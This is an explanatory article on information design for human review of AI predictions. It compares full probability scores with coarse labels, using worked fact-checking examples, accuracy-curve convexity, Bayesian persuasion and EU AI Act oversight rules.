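# Showing Reviewers an AI's Confidence: Full Scores or Coarse Labels

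## What an AI can tell a reviewer, and what the reviewer does with it

In many kinds of work, an AI system estimates a probability and a person makes the decision. A bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. Software scores a scan for signs of disease before a radiologist reads it. The system can show the person the exact probability, a coarse category such as red, yellow or green, or nothing. Economists treat the choice of what to show as a problem of information design, the theory of how much to tell someone who has a decision to make.

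In a simple fact-checking task, an AI reads a statement, such as "this bridge opened in 1932", and estimates the probability that it is true at 0.7. A human reviewer sees some version of that figure, can also look the statement up, and must answer "true" or "false". *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) uses this task to set out and test a theory of disclosure.

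### The AI assessment and calibration

The AI assessment, written θ, is the AI's own probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is "true". For the bridge, θ is 0.7. An AI is calibrated if 70% of all the statements to which it gives 0.7 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other value. Here are 1,000 statements from a calibrated AI that, to keep the table short, uses only five values:

| AI assessment (θ) | Statements | Of these, true | Share true |
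|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

The last row gives the base rate, the share of true statements in the whole collection. Someone who knows only which collection a statement came from should put its probability of being true at 0.58. An AI that gave 0.58 to every statement would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A better AI spreads its assessments towards 0 and 1 while staying calibrated.

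Language models are often miscalibrated when they state their own confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of resolving 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. The attempts had no fixed budget, so the exact size of the gap means little. More capable models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models did not always improve on older ones.

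A designer can repair this fault fairly easily if the scores still put cases in roughly the right order. ChatGPT's scores did, with a conjecture it resolved scoring higher than one it did not about 71% of the time. The designer needs a record of past scores and outcomes, and can then replace each raw score with the share of past cases with that score that came true. Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, sorting its raw scores into 200 bins. The designer has to repeat the repair when the mix of cases changes.

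### Ten assessments, four displays

A disclosure policy is the rule that turns each AI assessment into what the reviewer sees. The rule has to be fixed in advance because a reviewer who sees "likely true" can judge how informative that label is only by knowing which assessments get it. The idea of committing to such a rule goes back to Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 work on Bayesian persuasion. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) recounts that earlier work by Rayo and Segal had already found that the best policy for the sender generally groups situations into coarse categories. But the sender in such models may want to steer the receiver towards a particular action. In fact-checking, the designer and the reviewer both want the right answer, so a case for coarse labels has to rest on something else.

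Suppose an AI gives ten statements ten different assessments. Under full disclosure, the reviewer sees the exact figure for each statement. The three-label policy in the table uses the cut-offs that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for their own fact-checkers: below 0.40 the reviewer sees "likely false", from 0.40 up to 0.68 "uncertain", and from 0.68 "likely true". The two-label policy has one cut-off, at 0.5. The figures in brackets are disclosed probabilities, x, meaning the probability of "true" implied by what the reviewer sees. For a label, x is the average assessment of the cases that carry it.

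| Full disclosure | Three labels | Two labels | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | likely false (0.20) | false (0.25) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.20 | likely false (0.20) | false (0.25) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.30 | likely false (0.20) | false (0.25) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.40 | uncertain (0.50) | false (0.25) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.60 | uncertain (0.50) | true (0.80) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.70 | likely true (0.84) | true (0.80) | nothing (0.58) |
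| 0.80 | likely true (0.84) | true (0.80) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.85 | likely true (0.84) | true (0.80) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.90 | likely true (0.84) | true (0.80) | nothing (0.58) |
| 0.95 | likely true (0.84) | true (0.80) | nothing (0.58) |

Every column averages 0.58, because a policy can make the assessments coarser without changing their average. It can still change the assessment of a single case considerably. The bridge, at 0.70, counts as 0.84 under three labels, 0.80 under two and 0.58 when the reviewer sees nothing. Each figure is correct for the group of statements it covers, but depends on the mix of cases. With the same three-label cut-offs, the statements Agarwal and colleagues used had implied probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.81.

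### Combining the AI's figure with one's own evidence

The reviewer's private signal is what the reviewer learns about the case without the AI, from memory or from a search. Suppose a quick search gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether the statement is true or false, and that it gives "false" for the statement about the bridge. The AI's confidence that this statement is true is 0.7.

Of 1,000 statements with an assessment of 0.7, 700 are true and 300 are false. The search points to "false" for 30% of the true statements (210) and 70% of the false ones (also 210). So of the 420 statements for which the search points a reviewer to "false", exactly half are true.

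The same calculation is shorter in odds, the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false":

odds after the search = x / (1 − x) × Pr(signal if true) / Pr(signal if false)

= 0.7 / 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1

Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.5. If the search had pointed to "true", the second ratio would have been 0.7 / 0.3, giving odds of 49 to 9 and a probability of about 0.84. The base rate does not need to be added separately, because a calibrated assessment already includes it.

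The same search leads to a different answer when the display is different. A reviewer who sees "likely true" starts at 0.84, ends at 0.69 and answers "true". A reviewer who sees nothing starts at 0.58, ends at 0.37 and answers "false".

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the AI and the search err independently. Among true statements, and separately among false ones, the search must be no more likely to fail where the AI also does badly. If the search finds the same encyclopedia article the AI learned from, it partly repeats the AI's evidence. If it repeats that evidence entirely, an AI confidence of 0.7 should stay at 0.7 even when the search points to "true".

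### Why an ideal reviewer would want the full figure

An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information. Blackwell (1951) made this precise in *Comparison of Experiments*. One source is more informative than another if, whatever the decision, any risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the intuition that someone with the finer signal can always discard detail. A reviewer who sees 0.70 and knows the cut-offs can act as if they had seen only "likely true", so they can do at least as well with the number as with the label. The number can't be recovered from the label. Blackwell also proved that the ranking holds when an independent source is added to both, which covers a reviewer who runs their own search.

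"Never worse" leaves room for ties, and the ten statements contain one. Give them to an ideal reviewer whose search is right 70% of the time:

| Who decides, and with what | Expected share correct |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, full disclosure | 80% |
| Reviewer, three labels | 80% |
| Reviewer, two labels | 78% |
| Reviewer, no disclosure | 70% |
| AI alone | 78% |

This reviewer does as well with three labels as with exact figures, because knowing the exact figure within a label would never change the answer. With two labels, the reviewer cannot tell that the assessments of 0.40 and 0.60 are close calls, which the search should decide. The reviewer then repeats the AI's verdict and gets the same score as the AI alone.

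### Two ways in which real reviewers differ

Blackwell's result assumes that a reviewer gives each source its proper weight. When applied to accuracy, it also assumes that the display doesn't change the reviewer's own evidence, but neither assumption holds reliably.

The first problem is misweighting. Suppose the reviewer believes the search is right 90% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. The AI's figure is 0.8 and the search points to "false". The correct odds that the statement is true are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, so the answer should be "true". The reviewer in effect calculates 4 × 1/9, or about 0.44, and answers "false". On statements where the AI's figure is 0.8, the reviewer always follows the search and is right 70% of the time, when following the AI would give 80%. This is under-response, which means moving one's judgment less towards the AI assessment than the evidence warrants.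 Distrust of the AI would produce the same behaviour, so it is hard to distinguish from overconfidence in the search using the answers alone. Agarwal and colleagues found mainly overconfidence among their fact-checkers, whereas an earlier study of professional radiologists had pointed to distrust of the AI.

People can also err in the other direction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they know, although both draw on shared evidence. A reviewer who does this becomes too confident when the AI agrees with them.

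The second problem is that reviewers do less checking of their own when the AI seems confident, which economists call crowd-out. A reviewer who sees 0.95 has little reason to open a search engine. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the disclosed probability was 1 than when it was 0.5.

It can be reasonable for a reviewer to check less. Suppose that a thorough search always finds the truth, but the reviewer would accept a loss of up to 15 percentage points in accuracy to avoid doing it. Without the AI, the reviewer would be right 58% of the time by guessing "true". Searching adds 42 points, so the reviewer searches and accuracy is 100%. When the AI's figure is 0.90, searching would add only 10 points, so the reviewer skips it and accuracy on those statements falls to 90%. The reviewer is better off, counting the effort saved, and in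 that sense Blackwell's result still holds. However, an employer who cares only about correct answers is worse off for having shown the figure.

Either problem, if large enough, could mean that a vaguer display leads to more accurate decisions. There is some evidence that full disclosure can be the wrong default. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a policy that learns when to reveal supporting information and when to hold it back. On benchmark datasets, the policy beat both showing everything and showing nothing, though in two user studies its advantage varied by task. It governs when to show information, not how finely to show it. To choose between scores and labels, Agarwal and colleagues check whether the accuracy curve is convex. This curve plots the share of cases that reviewers decide correctly at each disclosed probability, and it is convex if a straight line between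 any two of its points never runs below it.

### Why a person still decides

If reviewers waste good information, the obvious alternative is to let the AI decide. In the example, the AI would be right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the unaided reviewer. One argument for keeping the reviewer is that they may know something the AI does not, which is how an ideal reviewer reaches 80%. But people keep the final decision even when they have no such knowledge to add. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* says the likely causes include overconfidence, belief in one's own expertise, and a tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, without considering how often one makes mistakes oneself. People affected by a decision also often prefer that a human make it.

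The law also favours human oversight. The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including credit scoring, CV-sorting software and exam scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under the Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design these systems to allow human oversight. As activeMind.legal reproduces the article, the people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too readily. The article does not require a person to decide every case, but it does rule out a system that nobody can overrule. The main compliance deadline for these uses is now 2 December 2027, and Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement left the oversight duty unchanged. An organisation that leaves every decision to a person gives up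 selective automation, in which the AI settles some cases alone and reviewers get the rest, and this makes the confidence display more important.

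## Theory: how the shape of human accuracy decides what to disclose

A designer can divide ten ordered assessments into groups of neighbours in 512 ways, and a real system produces far more than ten scores, so nobody can test every display on real reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure a single curve and use it to predict how accurate reviewers would be under any display. The curve already includes the combined effect of how reviewers form beliefs, where their biases lie and how hard they work, so the designer doesn't have to model each separately.

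### The accuracy curve and its key assumption

The accuracy curve, V(x), is the share of statements reviewers get right when the disclosed probability is x. If reviewers who see 0.6 get 64 of every 100 statements right, then V(0.6) is 0.64. To estimate the curve, a designer needs past decisions that reviewers made while looking at exact scores, along with the true answers. An organisation that already shows scores may have this data.

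V can measure things other than accuracy. If the designer only wanted reviewers to follow the AI, V(x) would be the share who give the answer the AI favours. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best policy for their fact-checkers under that aim, and it was a two-way signal. When the aim was to bring reviewers' own probability estimates close to the truth, full disclosure was best.

The method depends on one assumption, which is that a signal affects accuracy only through the probability it implies. This rules out two kinds of effect:

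- **Wording.** A green light, the phrase "likely true" and the figure 0.81 must all lead to the same accuracy if they all imply 0.81.
- **Spread.** Reviewers who see 0.7 must be right equally often whether every case behind that signal has an assessment of exactly 0.7, or half have 0.5 and half have 0.9.

Under this assumption, a curve measured on exact scores also predicts accuracy for labels no reviewer has seen. The fact-checking experiment showed every signal as a number, even under the three-label policy, so that wording could not affect the results. A designer who plans to show colours therefore has to accept the part of the assumption about wording without evidence from this experiment.

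### What a policy can do to the probabilities

If only the implied probability matters, the designer can ignore the label names and track how often each disclosed probability occurs. F denotes the distribution of the AI's assessments, and G denotes the distribution of disclosed probabilities. For the ten statements in the earlier table, F puts one tenth of the cases on each of ten values. Under the three-label policy, G puts three tenths of the cases at 0.20, two tenths at 0.50 and five tenths at 0.84.

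Whatever the policy, G is a mean-preserving contraction of F. Grouping cases and replacing each assessment with its group's average turns F into G, which keeps the overall average the same and moves the values closer together. The grouping may involve chance, for instance by giving half the statements at 0.6 one label and half another. Conversely, any mean-preserving contraction of F comes from some grouping, which a designer can use as the disclosure policy. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, uses this equivalence to turn the choice of a policy into the choice of a distribution.

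Disclosed probabilities can have the right average and still be more informative than the AI's assessments allow. Suppose a designer wants to disclose a probability of 0.1 for four of the ten statements and 0.9 for the other six. The average is 0.58, as it should be. But the four lowest assessments are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.25, so no label that covers four statements can imply a probability below 0.25.

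In general, G is a contraction of F if the two have the same mean and, at every threshold t, the average shortfall is no larger under G than under F. The shortfall is how far a probability falls below t, counted as zero if the probability is above t. At a threshold of 0.5, the assessments fall short by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which averages 0.10 over the ten statements. Under the designer's wish, four statements would fall short by 0.4 each, which averages 0.16, so the wish fails this test. The average shortfall equals the area under the cumulative distribution up to t. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) uses these areas, together with Blackwell's theorem, to characterise what a signal can achieve.

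The approach started with *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which the designer faces a looser limit. A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of all defendants, 30% are guilty. The prosecutor can choose what to investigate but must report the findings honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, believing each is guilty with probability 0.5, and acquits the other 40%, certain that they are innocent. The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average 0.3, which they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3).

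The prosecutor can do this because an investigation could in principle establish the whole truth. Suppose instead that the evidence could support only two levels of belief, 0.2 and 0.4, each in half the cases. Then no grouping of the reports could raise the judge's belief to 0.5, and nobody would be convicted. The designer of an AI display faces the same kind of limit, because the display can't contain more information than the AI has.

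### The designer's problem

A policy's accuracy is the accuracy at each disclosed probability, weighted by how often that probability occurs. The designer's problem is therefore:

maximize ∫ V(x) dG(x), where G is a mean-preserving contraction of F

For a policy with a few labels, the integral becomes a sum over the labels of the share of cases under each label times V at the probability the label implies. Full disclosure leaves F unchanged, so accuracy is ∫ V(x) dF(x). Under no disclosure, the implied probability is the base rate, φ, for every case, so accuracy is V(φ).

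For the earlier ideal reviewer, whose search is right 70% of the time, V(x) is the largest of x, 1 − x and 0.7. Averaging V(x) over the ten assessments gives the 80% already reported for full disclosure, and V(0.58) gives the 70% for no disclosure.

### Why the curvature matters

Suppose half the statements in a set have an assessment of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The designer can show each statement's figure, or give all the statements one label that implies the average, 0.7. The table gives three possible accuracy curves, which have the same values at 0.5 and 0.9 and differ only in between.

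| | Convex curve | Straight line | Concave curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy at 0.7 | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy at 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average if reviewers see 0.5 and 0.9 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average if reviewers see one label (0.7) | 70% | 80% | 85% |

Showing the two figures gives an accuracy equal to the average of the two end points, which lies on the straight line between them. Pooling gives the height of the curve at 0.7. A convex curve lies below the line, so pooling loses 10 points here, while a concave curve lies above it and pooling gains 5.

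The same comparison also works for labels that cover many assessments. Suppose one label covers equal numbers of statements at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and so implies 0.7. The designer could instead use one label for the statements at 0.6 and 0.8 and another for those at 0.7. Both would still imply 0.7, so by the key assumption accuracy would not change. If V is convex, separating 0.6 from 0.8 then helps, or at least does no harm. Kolotilin shows that a designer can break up any policy into pairs in this way, so to establish that full disclosure is best, it is enough to check that pooling two assessments never helps.

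If V is convex, full disclosure is optimal whatever the mix of cases. If V is a straight line, every policy gives the same accuracy, so the designer can choose the cheapest. If V is concave, the best policy is to show nothing. Showing nothing can also be optimal when V is not concave throughout. Kolotilin's exact condition for a smooth curve is that V never rises above its tangent at the base rate.

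### Does full disclosure need a convex curve?

Agarwal and colleagues state that full disclosure is suboptimal when V is not convex, but this depends on which assessments the AI produces. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time when the disclosed probability is 0.1 or 0.9, 60% at 0.4 and 0.6, and 70% at 0.5, with straight lines between these points. V is not convex because of the bump at 0.5. But if the AI only ever gives 0.1 or 0.9, full disclosure is still best, because any pooling would mean disclosing a probability between the two, where accuracy is below 90%.

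Suppose the same AI also gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6, equally often. Pooling these two scores under a label that implies 0.5 raises accuracy on those cases from 60% to 70%, so full disclosure is no longer optimal.

Kolotilin assumes that assessments spread continuously over an interval, with some cases in every part of it. For any one such distribution, full disclosure is optimal if and only if V is convex on that interval. Convexity is therefore necessary even when the designer wants full disclosure to be right for only one such mix of cases. If V is continuous but not convex, there are two points, a and b, with a stretch between them where the curve lies above the straight line joining them. The designer can pool a small slice of cases near a with a small slice near b, in proportions that put the pooled probability in that stretch. This raises accuracy, so full disclosure is not optimal.

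A model that scores loan applicants anywhere between 0.02 and 0.98 is close to Kolotilin's case. If the curve is not convex throughout that range, pooling some scores brings a gain. The size of the gain depends on how far the curve rises above the line and how many cases are nearby. The curve's shape outside the range doesn't matter, because averaging scores can't produce a disclosed probability there.

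### Why an ideal reviewer's curve is convex

For an ideal reviewer whose own evidence is independent of the AI's once the truth is given, convexity follows from a short argument. It starts with a reviewer who is not ideal at all but sticks to one decision rule, such as "answer whatever the search says". Suppose the rule gives the right answer for a share a of true statements and a share b of false ones. Among statements with a disclosed probability of x, a share x is true. The rule's accuracy is therefore:

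a·x + b·(1 − x)

This is a straight line in x. Without independence, the search might be more reliable at some values of x than at others, and a and b would not be constants.

With a search that is right 70% of the time and has only two possible results, there are four rules:

| Decision rule | Right when true (a) | Right when false (b) | Accuracy at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "true" | 100% | 0% | x |
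| Always answer "false" | 0% | 100% | 1 − x |
| Follow the search | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Answer the opposite of the search | 30% | 30% | 0.3 |

An ideal reviewer uses the best rule at each x, answering "false" below 0.3, following the search from 0.3 to 0.7, and answering "true" above 0.7. The accuracy curve is therefore the upper envelope of the lines, which is the highest line at each x.

An upper envelope of straight lines is always convex. For example, 0.7 is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. The accuracy of the rule that is best at 0.7 is a straight line, so its value at 0.7 is the average of its values at 0.5 and 0.9. The ideal reviewer can also use this rule at 0.5 and 0.9, and may do better with another, so V(0.5) and V(0.9) are each at least as high as the rule's accuracy at that point. Their average is therefore at least V(0.7). The same argument works for any two points and any point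 between them.

More detailed evidence adds more lines. Suppose the search can also come back unclear. For true statements, it confirms the claim 60% of the time, is unclear 30% of the time and contradicts it 10% of the time. For false statements, it confirms the claim 10% of the time, is unclear 30% of the time and contradicts it 60% of the time. Two new rules are useful. Answering "true" only when the search confirms the claim has an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.3x, and answering "true" unless the search contradicts it has an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.3x. The lines cross at 0.5, where the reviewer is right 75% of the time. At 0.4 and 0.6, the reviewer can be right 78% of the time. Pooling those two assessments under "uncertain" therefore lowers accuracy by three points, whereas it made no difference with the cruder search. The distinction matters when the search is unclear, because the better answer is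 then "false" at 0.4 and "true" at 0.6.

The ideal reviewer's curve also never falls below the larger of x and 1 − x, since the reviewer can always go along with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that, conversely, any convex curve that stays above this floor is the accuracy curve of some ideal reviewer with independent evidence. However, convexity alone is little evidence of how well people reason. A reviewer who ignores the AI and always follows the search has a flat curve at 70%, which is convex but well below the floor of 90% when x is 0.9.

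The argument guarantees a convex curve only for an ideal reviewer. A reviewer who gives the AI's confidence too much or too little weight still uses one of these rules at each x, but not always the best one. For a reviewer who puts in less effort when the AI seems sure, the envelope describes accuracy minus a penalty for effort, and accuracy alone may not be convex.

### Two curves that favour labels

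Agarwal and colleagues draw two non-convex curves for which partial disclosure is best. In the first, the designer should use one label for low assessments and another for high ones, and show exact figures only in the middle. This shape can arise when reviewers under-respond most to confident assessments. In the second, the designer should show exact figures at the extremes and use a single label for the middle. This shape can arise when information from the AI makes reviewers put in much less effort.

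The table gives an invented example of each, for an AI that produces five assessments equally often. In the first example, reviewers are also right 85% of the time at 0.2 and at 0.8. Both curves are straight lines between the given points. Where a label replaces the exact score, the number in brackets is the probability the label implies.

| AI assessment | First curve, exact score | First curve, extremes pooled | Second curve, exact score | Second curve, middle pooled |
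|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 85% (0.2) | 90% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% (0.2) | 70% | 80% (0.5) |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% (0.5) |
| 0.7 | 70% | 85% (0.8) | 70% | 80% (0.5) |
| 0.9 | 85% | 85% (0.8) | 90% | 90% |
| Average | 74% | 80% | 80% | 84% |

On the first curve, accuracy stops rising at 0.8, so confidence above that level doesn't help reviewers. Pooling 0.9 with 0.7 under one label shifts some of that excess confidence to the weaker cases. On the second curve, reviewers do well at 0.5 and badly at 0.3 and 0.7, and a single label makes all three scores look like 0.5.

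A method from the literature on persuasion shows that no policy can do better than 80% on the first curve. It uses a convex curve, the ceiling, that never runs below V. Since the ceiling is convex, its average is highest under full disclosure, and since V never exceeds it, no policy for V can beat that average. For the first curve, the ceiling can be two straight lines that start from 60% at 0.5 and pass through 85% at 0.2 and 0.8. Its heights at the five assessments are 93.3%, 76.7%, 60%, 76.7% and 93.3%, which average 80%. The policy in the table reaches this average, so it is optimal. For the second curve, a ceiling with heights of 90%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 90% gives a limit of 84% in the same way.

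Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, interpret such a ceiling as a set of prices. In their analogy, the designer is a shopper who buys beliefs for the reviewer and pays with the information available at the start. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, extend the method to problems in which more than one number matters, such as a choice among three or more diagnoses, where a single probability can't describe what the reviewer knows.

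Kolotilin works out where the labels should begin when assessments vary continuously and the designer groups the extreme ones under labels. If the designer shows exact scores below a cut-off and the label "high" above it, then at the best cut-off, revealing a case's score and labelling it "high" must serve the designer equally well, because otherwise moving the cut-off would help.

### When the assumption fails

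The key assumption allows for a good deal of human error. It holds for an ideal reviewer with independent evidence, including one who decides how hard to search after seeing the AI's signal. It also holds for a reviewer who misweights the AI's odds and the odds from their own search, as long as their response depends only on the disclosed probability. Such errors change the shape of V, but V still predicts accuracy under labels.

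The assumption generally fails when a reviewer's evidence overlaps with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a reviewer whose private signal always equals the AI assessment. If the AI shows 0.5 and the assessment really is 0.5, the reviewer's signal adds nothing, and the reviewer is right half the time. If the AI instead uses one label for two kinds of case, half with an assessment of 0 and half with an assessment of 1, the label also implies 0.5. But the reviewer can tell from the private signal which kind of case it is, so accuracy is 100%, and V(0.5) would have to equal both 50% and 100%.

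In this example, a curve measured on exact scores predicts that reviewers shown the label would be right 50% of the time, when they would get every case right. With less overlap, the calculation can still underestimate reviewers' accuracy with labels, but by a smaller amount.

The fact-checking experiment found some overlap between people's evidence and the AI's. When participants worked without the AI, the correlation between their assessments and the AI's was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. A more direct check was to plot participants' accuracy against the AI's hidden score. An ideal reviewer who can't see the score can't adjust their decision rule to it, so if the evidence is independent, the plot should be a straight line. It was curved, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people.

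The effect on the predictions was small. Without any AI information about individual statements, participants classified 68.9% of them correctly, compared with the 67.3% predicted from the curve. If the human and AI evidence had been perfectly correlated, the prediction would have been 73.5%, so the actual figure lies about a quarter of the way from the first prediction to the second. The evidence may well overlap more when professionals read the same file as the model than it did in this study, where participants searched the web and GPT-4o had no internet access.

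Agarwal and colleagues also give a weaker assumption that still supports full disclosure. Accuracy may depend on the whole set of assessments behind a signal, not just their average, but the signal's wording must still make no difference. A label that mixes 0 and 1 can then have a different accuracy from an exact 0.5. Convexity here means that merging two signals into one never raises average accuracy. If that holds, full disclosure is still the best display.

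An ideal reviewer meets this condition even when the evidence overlaps, as long as effort is fixed and the reviewer knows how the two sources are related. The reason is again Blackwell's point that a reviewer who sees separate labels can always treat them as one. In the example with 0 and 1, separate labels and the merged label both give 100%.

The weaker assumption requires far more data. A designer can plot V from decisions made with exact scores, but predicting accuracy for every possible label under the weaker assumption requires knowing how reviewers perform on every possible mixture of assessments, and there are infinitely many. The fact-checking data contain no sign that merging signals would have helped, so Agarwal and colleagues think full disclosure was very likely the best display for their participants, even though the stronger assumption did not hold exactly.

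## Theory: how much is lost by using three labels

Even where full disclosure is best, a designer may want to show only a few labels, perhaps because reviewers read them faster or because a form has room for three boxes. The resulting loss depends on how many labels there are, where the cut-offs fall and where V bends.

### The best K labels

Suppose the designer can use at most K labels, each covering an unbroken range of assessments. The problem is to choose the K − 1 cut-offs that

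maximize Σ Pr(θ falls in range k) × V(average θ in range k)

where the sum runs over the K ranges. K = 1 means no disclosure, and as K grows the policy approaches full disclosure. The ten statements in the earlier tables allow 36 such policies with three labels.

Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023) prove in *Coarse Information Design* that when V is convex, the designer loses nothing by considering only labels that each cover an unbroken range of scores. Suppose "likely true" covered a statement at 0.4 while "uncertain" covered one at 0.6. Swapping the two statements would move the labels' average scores further apart, which raises average accuracy or leaves it unchanged because V is convex.

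The loss from using a single label can be measured with the tangent to V at the average probability of the cases under that label. For an ideal reviewer, the tangent shows how accurate the decision rule chosen for the label would be at each exact assessment. Because the tangent is straight, its average over these cases equals V at their average probability, so the loss is the average gap between V and the tangent. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) uses the same gap to measure the harm from treating a group of cases as equally probable. Nothing is lost if V is straight across the label's range, but accuracy is lost if V bends within it, because a different rule would be better for some of the cases.

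### A curve with three straight pieces

In this example, the ideal reviewer's search is again right 70% of the time. V(x) is the largest of 1 − x, 0.7 and x, so it falls until x = 0.3, stays flat until x = 0.7 and then rises. The AI's assessments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of cases in any range equals the range's width, and the average assessment in that range is its midpoint.

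| Display | Implied probabilities | Share of cases × accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 × 0.70 | 70% |
| Two labels, cut at 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 | 75% |
| Three labels, cut at 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 | 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.85 | 79% |
| Three labels, cut at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.95 | 75% |
| Full score | every value | 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.85 | 79% |

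The last row has the same arithmetic as the third. As the score rises from 0 to 0.3, the AI's accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to 70%, which averages 85%. Between 0.7 and 1 it climbs back from 70% to 100%, so the average is the same. With cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, the three labels mean "follow the AI's no", "use your own judgment" and "follow the AI's yes". As with the ten statements, this reviewer gains nothing from seeing the exact score.

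Three labels with badly placed cut-offs do no better than two. When the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.9, the middle label also covers assessments from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9, which are 40% of all cases. The reviewer relies on the search in these cases and is right 70% of the time, but would be right 80% of the time by following the AI. This lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on 40% of cases, or four points overall.

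Small mistakes in placement are cheap, however. If the cut-offs are c and 1 − c, for any c up to 0.5, accuracy is

0.79 − (c − 0.3)²

Cutting at 0.25 and 0.75 costs a quarter of a percentage point. Cutting into equal thirds costs about a tenth of a point.

The measured curve for fact-checkers was also close to three straight line segments. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted 73.2% accuracy with the best three labels and 73.5% with full scores. They later ran an experiment and found no clear difference between the two.

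An ideal reviewer needs one label for each decision rule worth using, so a reviewer with richer private evidence needs more labels. In the earlier example where the search could also come back unclear, four rules were useful, and V bends at about 0.14, 0.5 and 0.86. With assessments again spread evenly, four labels cut at those points match the full score's 83.9%. The best three labels reach 83.2%, and two labels cut at 0.5 reach 82.5%. The best three labels are asymmetric, with cut-offs at 0.14 and 0.5 or the mirror image, because dropping the rule "always answer true" (or "always answer false") loses less than dropping one of the middle rules.

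### A smoothly bending curve

In practice reviewers differ, and averaging over them rounds off the corners. Imagine a large pool of ideal reviewers whose searches range evenly in reliability from 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 100%. At a disclosed probability of 0.8, the 60% of reviewers with searches less reliable than 0.8 follow the AI and are right 80% of the time. The other 40% follow their own search and are right 90% of the time on average. Accuracy for the pool is 84%. The same calculation at any x gives a quadratic curve:

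V(x) = 0.75 + (x − 0.5)²

This curve bends equally everywhere, so replacing scores with any label loses something. Suppose again that the assessments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. Averaging V over the disclosed probabilities gives 0.75 plus their variance, which is their average squared distance from 0.5. The gain from a disclosure policy is therefore the variance of the probabilities it discloses.

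Values spread evenly over a range of width w have a variance of w²/12. The full scores cover a range of width 1, so full disclosure gains 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points. Now divide the range into K labels of equal width, 1/K. The variance that remains within each label is 1/(12K²). Total variance is the variance within labels plus the variance between their averages, and reviewers see only the second part:

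gain from K labels = 1/12 − 1/(12K²) = (1/12) × (1 − 1/K²)

So K labels capture a share of 1 − 1/K² of the gain from full disclosure.

| Labels (K) | Share of the gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no disclosure) | 0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 81.3% |
| 3 | 89% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 94% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 96% | 83.0% |
| Full score | 100% | 83.3% |

The shares are the same for any convex quadratic curve, because a sharper bend increases the gain and the loss by the same factor. Lyu and colleagues confirm that equal widths are optimal when the assessments are evenly spread and the curvature is constant.

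### What economists have proved about coarse categories

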